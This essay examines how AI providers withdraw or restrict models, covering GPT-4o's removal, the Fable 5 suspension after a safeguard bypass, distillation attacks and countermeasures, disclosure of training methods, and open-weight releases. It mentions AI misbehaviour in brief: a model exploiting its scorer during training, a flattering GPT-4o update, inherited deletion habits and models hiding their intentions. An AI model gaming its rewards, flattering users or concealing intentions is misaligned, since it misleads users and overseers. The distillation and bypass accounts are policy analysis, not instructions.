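A provider may also need to undo a withdrawal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The software developer Simon Willison recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that there was no transition period. Many users objected, and on 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again. GPT-4o had stayed available through the API, so OpenAI mainly had to add it back to ChatGPT's model menu.

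*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the protest's hashtag between 6 and 14 August. About 13 per cent described dependence on the model for work or similar tasks, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. One user, who treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all involved in the protest, so they show why some people objected but can't be used to estimate how many users felt the same.

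OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day and that newer models had gained some of the qualities people missed. According to Willison, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1 per cent could still mean several hundred thousand people.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that a provider loses its chance to control a model's behaviour once attachment to the model has spread. The second removal suggests that the provider can regain that chance. After giving most users time to move to other models, OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o despite continuing protests. Users who had not moved still lost something that the newer models did not replace. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026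 and concluded that a newer version is not necessarily an effective replacement from the users' point of view.

API customers can often avoid unwanted model changes by choosing a *snapshot*, a dated version that the provider promises not to alter. Customers who preferred the later GPT-4o did not have this option. Wu notes that OpenAI offered that version in the API only under a name that always pointed to the latest update, and removed it on 17 February 2026. The newest remaining snapshot dated from November 2024. OpenAI may well still have the later weights, but its customers cannot go back to them.

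### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of security partners Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone's access.

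The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) was running a program that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and the program received its first error at 9:59 pm. Anthropic had therefore taken less than five hours to withdraw a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

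The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that some less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify a recall, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter gave outsiders no specific details of its concern to weigh against Anthropic's argument.

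Anthropic could end access on its own, but it needed the government's agreement to restore it. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, more than 18 days after Willison had lost access. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Those Anthropic published include giving government testers earlier access to new models and telling officials quickly about serious bypasses.

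Customers got Fable 5 back with stricter filters. A new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a group called BridgeMind reran its tests and saw Fable 5's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9. BridgeMind blamed the drop on requests going to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the result.

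Even a small change in a filter can affect many people, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. In an invented example, customers send 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones a day. A classifier that blocks 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones stops 950 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. If a stricter setting raises these rates to 99 and 1 per cent, it stops 40 more harmful requests and 90,000 more harmless ones. Anthropic made the same kind of trade-off when it deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign.

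### What customers and rivals keep

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers kept every program, report and answer the model had already given them. Anthropic stores Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The stored data helps Anthropic find out what a harmful user received and perhaps warn the victims, but storing it does not retrieve the answers and somewhat reduces everyone else's privacy.

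Businesses that had built on Fable 5 could keep its existing output but could not generate more. The error message that Willison received recommended Opus 4.8. A company can make that switch in minutes by changing the model's name in its software, but it then has to check that its product still works, because two models may respond differently to the same instructions. Companies whose products depended on something only Fable 5 could do had no substitute.

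Rivals also learn from a launch what is possible. A company that doubts whether a model can work through a week-long programming project may hesitate to spend $100 million on training one. Once it has seen a competitor's model do this, it will no longer have that doubt, even if the competitor later withdraws the model.

### How distillation works

A rival can gain much more than this by distilling the model. It writes a large number of prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as repairing software. It sends them to the hosted model, called the *teacher*, and saves the answers. It can then discard those that fail an automatic check, such as programs that do not run, and train its own model, the *student*, on the rest. For an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on to a prompt x, training adjusts the student's weights to minimise:

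L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. A token that the student gives a probability of 10 per cent adds about 2.3 to the total, while one at 50 per cent adds only 0.7. Training reduces this total, which makes the student more likely to produce each of the teacher's tokens. Distillers want the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers because a page of working gives the student hundreds of steps to imitate that a bare answer leaves out.

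The teacher model can also grade answers for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A student model trained on such grades makes its own attempts and learns which ones Claude would rate highly.

### What the student learns

The student does not receive the teacher's weights, and how much of the teacher's ability it acquires varies greatly with the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model with about 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from three commercial models. On school-level maths problems, the student's accuracy rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 3 per cent when it trained only on questions and final answers. On harder problems, it reached 12 to 16 per cent with worked solutions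 and 11 per cent with only questions and final answers. A larger student might have gained more from the harder material.

Better training methods let a rival learn more from the same API access. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student model that consults a stronger model while practising long tasks, then learns by having its own attempts scored in light of that advice. Tested without the adviser, it scored 59.8 on average, compared with 55.4 for a student that imitated the responses from those consultations and 52.1 for one that learned from its own unaided successes. The adviser helped, but the student learned much of this from practice, which the rival has to pay for itself.

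Distilled models can also copy the appearance of a teacher's reasoning better than its purpose. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) finds that distilled students made their answers about 2.4 times as long however hard the problem was, whereas their teachers adjusted their effort to the task.

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original. This is certainly true of its classifiers, which are separate systems that a distiller never receives. But habits that are part of the model may transfer. *Imprinting* (2026) finds that a teacher's leaning towards safety or pragmatism can pass to a student through correct answers to ordinary tasks, even when the two have different base models. Bad habits can transfer too. In one experiment in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students of teachers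 that tended to delete things chose deletion 35.5 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 1.2 per cent. Results ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent across three training runs. A distilled model may therefore inherit some of its teacher's caution, but its developer can remove refusals from the data or train the caution away.

### Evidence from Anthropic and the US government

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider that withdraws a model a week after launch may therefore be too late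 to prevent distillation.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and details attached to the requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's logs, and the company uses the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. But OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries.

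Seven months later, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies describe distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

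They base this judgement on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are weak evidence of how much the student models gained. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.1 per cent of the 28.5 trillion on which Z.ai pre-trained GLM-5. A company with this data would therefore still have to build its own base model. The data could matter far more in post-training, where, as Bengio and colleagues noted, a thousand good examples can make a difference.

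Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until August. Data from GPT-5 may have gone into a later version of V3.

The advisory also accuses Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total because of the suspension. Moonshot could have collected a lot of data in that time, but it probably could have used that data only in the last stages of training.

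In a White House memo from April 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a more limited claim. He wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his view that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities. His account fits the experiments better than the agencies' does.

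People also disagree about what counts as wrongdoing. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusations in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic says that developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. It objects to the false accounts and to competitors taking abilities they did not develop. Whether the distiller broke the rules makes little difference to reversibility, because a provider cannot remove what a student model has learned, whether the data came from a paying customer or a fraudster.

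### Making distillation harder

A provider can look for accounts that run day and night or reach their usage limit as soon as they open. Distillers avoid notice by spreading their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about what a busy ordinary customer might send in a month. Bans work only temporarily, because resellers replace the closed accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

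The provider can also make its answers less useful for training. If it hides the model's reasoning and shows only a summary, the student learns less, though *The Distillation Game* found that summaries still produced some improvement. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested having a model write sound reasoning and then rewriting it to be less useful for training, which lowered the accuracy of students trained on it. But telling the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning from the start left students within 3 per cent of their usual accuracy.

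The US agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can send suspects to weaker models without telling them. Secrecy makes it harder for distillers to adapt, but an honest customer who is wrongly suspected will get worse answers and won't know to complain.

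None of these measures affects data that a rival has already collected. If the rival trains a model on that data and publishes the weights, anyone can use the abilities the model learned, and the rival cannot withdraw them either. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and other models by mid-2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights that August. If GLM-5.3 was trained on some of that data, anyone who downloads it can now use some of the abilities that OpenAI offered only through its own servers.

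### Restricting access

A provider can make a release easier to reverse by letting in only a few users at first. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which it gave only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI's registration requirement for its strongest cyber models has a similar effect. When a model has few users and the provider knows who they are, misuse is easier to trace. Fewer people also depend on the model, so withdrawing it disrupts fewer businesses.

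Distillation also becomes slower and easier to notice. If each partner may send 1,000 requests a day, a single partner would need 150 days to collect the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. A group of 24,000 public accounts could collect as many in an afternoon, with no more than seven requests each.

A small group of users may not reveal the faults that matter to a larger one. Security teams that use a model to search for software flaws are unlikely to discover that it encourages lonely people to make rash decisions. OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o in April 2025 included ordinary users, but it measured the wrong thing. Before giving the next group access, a provider needs to decide what evidence would make it stop, and check that its current users could produce that evidence.

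Much of the harm from restricting access falls on the users who are excluded. An independent researcher or a small hospital may have software flaws to fix but no relationship with the provider, and so has to rely on weaker tools or wait for others to find the flaws. The export controls of June 2026 were a crude restriction, since they excluded people by nationality regardless of their work. When the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. Safeguards can also shut out legitimate users, as Hugging Face found after the July attack.

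Restricting access helps defenders most if they can repair important software before attackers obtain a similar model. If a rival will publish one in six months, the defenders with access have six months to find flaws and get users to install the fixes. Admitting more defenders would speed this up, but each new organisation also gives intruders another possible way in and the provider more people to question if something goes wrong.

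## Publishing the methods

A developer can keep a model on its own servers and still publish how it trained the model. If it changes its mind, it can remove the paper from its website and ask the journal to retract it, but readers will still know the method. Journals retract papers so that researchers stop relying on false results. If the developer regrets publishing a method because it works, a retraction won't stop people using it and may attract new readers.

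A reader may not have to remember much. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek about a model that reasons step by step, relies on a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question and a program scores them. GRPO then gives each answer an *advantage*:

advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

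If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how far a single step can change the model. An engineer who has read this once can write it down again years later. Textbooks and surveys also describe the method. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out DeepSeek's whole procedure stage by stage, so withdrawing the original paper would not make the method hard to find.

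### Four degrees of disclosure

Developers can disclose a lot or a little about a method, and each further disclosure leaves readers with less to do themselves.

| What the developer discloses | What readers gain | What they still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| That a result is possible | Confidence that the effort can succeed | Find a method |
| The general idea | A direction for their search | Work out the details, with many failed attempts |
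| The full recipe | The steps, their order and the settings | Write the software, collect the data and pay for training |
| Working code with data | Software they can run | Pay for training and adapt the code to their machines |

A developer can always disclose more later, but it can't go back to having disclosed less.

Who gains most depends on what is disclosed. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. A national intelligence agency with its own AI laboratory may not need the paper, and a petty fraudster may not understand it. A new insight mainly helps strong research groups that had come close to finding it. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones could write it themselves from the paper. Weights help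 people who can't afford to train the model.

### How a method differs from weights

Someone with the right hardware can use a model the same day they download its weights, but someone who reads a published method has to train the model first. *DeepSeek-R1* lists hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power as requirements for its method. The method also needs a strong base model. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Publishing a method therefore takes longer to have an effect than publishing weights and reaches fewer people, although readers can skip the most expensive step if they can download a base model's weights.

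Some training recipes also work only for tasks whose answers can be scored reliably. A program can check a maths answer or run code against test cases, but it can't reliably judge whether an essay is good. DeepSeek found that when another model did the scoring, long training led the model being trained to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, so DeepSeek used that kind of score only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

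In the long run, though, a method can matter more than any one set of weights. R1's weights have gained no abilities since January 2025 except through fine-tuning, and newer open models have overtaken them. GRPO can be applied to each new base model. DeepSeek's researchers first published it in 2024 in work on a 7-billion-parameter maths model, then used it to train R1, which is almost a hundred times as large. Other people can also improve a method, including people its inventors would not have chosen to help.

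Published methods also become cheaper to use. Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*, linked to instructions by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in 90 minutes for $20. A developer that publishes a method only a few companies can afford to use should expect that many more people will be able to afford it within a few years.

### Months brought forward

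If other people would soon have found the method anyway, publishing it changes when they get it but not whether they do. The simplest measure of a publication's effect is the number of months by which it brings that date forward:

months brought forward = date others would have had the method without publication − date they have it with publication

Publishing a method speeds up some groups more than others. A rival company may get the method two months sooner than it otherwise would, and a criminal gang ten years sooner. To estimate the harm, the developer would multiply the months each group gains by the harm that group could do in a month. It could estimate the benefits in the same way.

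Once a method is published, nobody can observe when others would have found it on their own. Research groups keep their unfinished work secret, so a developer deciding whether to publish doesn't know how close the others are. Announcing a result also changes how hard other groups try, so it is hard to say afterwards whether a rival that succeeded would have done so without the announcement.

A single average can also mislead. Suppose a method has an 80 per cent chance of being rediscovered in 3 months and a 20 per cent chance of being rediscovered in 60. The average is 14.4 months, but the most likely outcome is 3 months, and most of the value of keeping the secret comes from the less likely case.

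A developer that counts only the effect of its own paper may also underestimate the combined effect of several developers publishing. Suppose five companies would find the same method independently, two months apart, and nobody else would find it for 30 months. The first company expects the second to publish, so it calculates that its own paper makes the method public only two months sooner. The others could reason the same way about whoever comes next. But if all five kept the method secret, it would not become public for 30 months. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think researchers should ignore the prospect that someone else will publish, and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

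That question makes sense for a professional body drawing up rules, but less sense for a company that can't influence the other four, since its own silence would gain only two months.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It published a paper on the method but held back the largest version of the model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages that year, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose of the staged release as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

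Other groups built the model themselves during the same months. OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of them kept their versions private, and some organisations with similar models, including Hugging Face, also staged their releases.

A single group ended the delay later in August, when two master's students at Brown University released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models and that the training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Google provided the computing power. OpenAI hadn't said exactly how it filtered its data and, according to the students, didn't answer their questions. But their copy performed about as well as OpenAI's model on most of the standard datasets they tried.

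The students saved a lot of work by adapting code from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study machine-written fake news. Grover's developers had published their code to help people defend against it. OpenAI had no control over what others disclosed about models similar to GPT-2, and Grover's code, combined with what OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-2, made copying easy.

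Replication still took skill that papers don't teach. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, another student who built a version that year complains at length about confusing documentation and error messages. He decided not to release his model, according to OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

During OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

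GPT-2's history is good evidence that withholding weights gains only a few months once the method is public and training is cheap. OpenAI published GPT-2's method at the start, so the case is poor evidence about what withholding a method would achieve. No one can tell whether the delay prevented harm, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to help propagandists much even if OpenAI had released it immediately.

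Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating some. He was more cautious in 2024. In *3rd June 2024*, Willison (2024) quotes him on the difficulty of predicting how severe future risks will be and the problem with using imagined risks to justify present policy.

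### From o1 to R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) reports that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in a difficult maths contest for American high-school students, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. It also says that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. Rivals learned from this that the result was possible and broadly how OpenAI had achieved it. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the scoring rules or the data. It also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

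DeepSeek had released a preview of its own reasoning model by November, and on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement, it released R1 with a paper and the weights. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the same contest. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

The paper describes the training method in detail. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked examples. The model earned points for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning in the required place. It produced about 5.3 million answers in 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. Its score on the maths contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches without being taught to. But its reasoning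 was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model on a selection of its best answers together with other material, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of R1 at $300,000. That figure excludes the base model, which cost far more.

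Withholding the recipe therefore gave OpenAI about four months before DeepSeek published one that worked. The dates fit two explanations of how DeepSeek got there. It had published GRPO months before OpenAI announced o1, so it was already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, and it might have reached R1 at about the same time if OpenAI had said nothing. Or the announcement might have persuaded DeepSeek to put far more effort into an approach it now knew could succeed, in which case the least detailed disclosure had the largest effect.

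DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made this accusation, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. At the time, neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying other models' examples, but acknowledges in its paper that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1 is therefore not a clear case of independent rediscovery.

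R1 also can't show what publishing a recipe does by itself, because anyone who didn't want to follow the recipe could download the finished model.

### Disclosure in 2026

DeepSeek later disclosed more when it submitted R1 to peer review at *Nature*, a step that Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* calls rare for an AI company. It clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data, in response to the reviewers' comments. An expanded version of the paper, freely available since January 2026, gives settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps in each training stage.

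The largest American developers still tend to announce new abilities the way OpenAI announced o1, with test results and a general account of the method. Developers of open models usually say more about their training. OpenAI and Anthropic have become fairly open about some of their failures, such as the grading mistakes they disclosed in 2026, but outsiders can't tell what either company has kept to itself.

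Secrecy also makes a model harder to assess. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* quotes Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the R1 paper, as saying that the risks of such systems are very hard to evaluate unless developers publicly share much of the process.

### Openness and the race between developers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) before any of these models existed. He expects openness to be beneficial in the short term, mainly because more people can use good ideas at little cost. He worries about the final stages of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race will be closer, and the leader may be unable to pause without losing its place. He imagines a system that needs six months of safety work after everything else is finished.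 In a close race, a team that did this work might be overtaken by a less careful one.

Publishing a method can make a later pause in training use up a larger share of the leader's lead, even if the method itself is harmless. An 11-day pause uses up 9 per cent of a four-month lead. If the leader publishes a method that saves its rival two months, the lead shrinks to two months and the same pause uses up 18 per cent of it.

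Openness also makes it less likely that one group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) writes that many people fear such a concentration of power, and she considers the fear justified. Bostrom agrees that openness reduces this danger but thinks its effect on the race probably matters more if the aim is to avoid a permanent catastrophe. Readers who trust the leading developers less than their rivals will weigh these two effects differently.

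He also considers starting open and becoming secretive later. Methods published early would have spread by the critical stage anyway, so early openness has little downside. But being able to reverse the policy is a drawback, because a company that can close at any time can't credibly promise to share advanced AI, and such a promise might have given its rivals less reason to race. The plan also requires somebody to recognise the critical stage in time to stop publishing.

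### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe ask the narrower question of whether publishing a method helps people who would misuse it more than people trying to stop them. AI researchers who favour openness often answer by analogy with computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders because a software company can write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet.

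In other fields, published methods are less useful to defenders. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a nuclear bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to these cases, because misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. Nobody can send out a correction that stops people trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but it would have to monitor calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a published detector to select the fakes it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research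 does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They don't weigh the other benefits of publishing, which could still outweigh the harm.

Publishing AI methods differs less sharply from disclosing software flaws now that AI models find such flaws themselves. Users can still install a fix for each flaw. But a published method for training these models helps attackers keep finding new ones, so defenders have to keep finding and fixing flaws before attackers can use them.

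The order in which people learn of a method can matter more than the date. Suppose defenders need six months to prepare once they know about it, and attackers would discover it themselves in eight. If the developer publishes now, attackers can use the method for six months before defenders are ready. If it tells nobody, and defenders learn of the method only when attackers start using it, attackers still get six months, but eight months later. If it privately tells the defenders now, they are ready two months before attackers discover the method. This works only if the defenders keep the secret and a defence is possible. If no defence is possible, publishing gives attackers the method eight months early.

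### Withholding safety methods

A developer that keeps a method secret can publish it later, but it cannot recover the time that other people spent without it. This loss can be serious if the method makes models safer. Suppose a company finds a reliable way to detect that a model has learned to hide its intentions, and keeps it secret for a year to stay ahead of its competitors. During that year, other developers train models that hide their intentions, release some of them, and use their outputs to train others. When the company publishes the method, those developers can test their models, but they cannot take back weights that people have downloaded or undo what the models have done.

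Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things. He also suggests that outsiders may contribute more to safety than to performance. A developer can more easily deceive itself about a model's safety than about its abilities, because tests of ability have clearer results. People outside the company are less likely to share its optimism.

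His proviso covers many real cases. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. Publishing exactly how a filter against dangerous requests works helps other companies build one, but also helps users get around it. When OpenAI released its detector for GPT-2's text, it acknowledged that adversaries could use it to evade detection. A developer can often publish part of the work, such as how it trained a filter and what the filter failed to catch, while keeping the working version private. It can also give the full details to other developers under an agreement, so they don't have to wait while it decides what is safe to publish.

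## Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives people a finished model, which they can use without doing the training that a published method would require. It also gives up the controls an API would give it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two of OpenAI's releases from 2025. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI went back to the earlier version within days. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August. People were later downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

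### Why nobody can collect the copies

A downloaded model is an ordinary set of files. Whoever has it can copy it to a disk, upload it to another site or pass it to a colleague without the developer knowing. A hosting site counts downloads but has no list of who holds copies. The count doesn't show how many copies exist either, because one company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times and a single person's download may be copied to a thousand machines.

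Near-perfect cooperation would not be enough to undo a release. If 10,000 people hold a copy and 99.9 per cent of them delete it when the developer asks, ten copies remain, and any one of their owners can upload the model again. By contrast, a carmaker that recalls 99.9 per cent of its faulty cars has removed almost all the danger, because the remaining cars can't be copied.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of published weights. They still see some use in removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, because making it harder to find is a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions. More determined people can look for a copy on another site or one that someone has kept at home.

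Corrections spread less well than the original model. A developer can publish a repaired version, but companies that fine-tuned the old one must repeat their training and testing before switching, so even careful companies may delay. Anyone using the flaw to cause harm has no reason to install the correction. Tse and colleagues point out that when many products depend on a few open models, an uncorrected flaw can make them fail together.

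The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the systems Claude runs on. If the same people had used an open model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

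### Three attempts to withdraw a model

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another's computers instead of a central server. Meta sent copyright complaints to sites that hosted copies or links, and GitHub removed a popular download tool. But the torrent worked as long as anyone kept sharing it, and programmers were soon running the smallest model on laptops.

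A team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took it down within about a day, saying it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then, other people had already downloaded the weights and reposted them on Hugging Face, where the team could not remove them. Running the test first would have delayed the release slightly, but by the time the team noticed the omission, a bad result could no longer have stopped people from using the model.

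In the autumn of 2025, Google withdrew its open model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, after US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a criminal accusation against her. Google could end access on its own website immediately, but it kept Gemma available through its API. It did not try to recall the weights, which anyone could still download.

The first two cases suggest that the licence affects how much a withdrawal can achieve. Meta had given LLaMA to researchers on restrictive terms, so it had legal grounds for asking other sites to remove copies. Microsoft had published WizardLM-2 under a standard open-source licence that allows redistribution, so re-uploading it was lawful. A developer that chooses such a licence therefore gives up most of its power to make the model harder for casual users to find.

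A restrictive licence also gives limited protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. To enforce a licence, the developer has to discover the breach, identify whoever is responsible and find a court with power over them.

### What a legal recall could reach

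Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make any safety commitments the provider offers binding. Under Article 101, a provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

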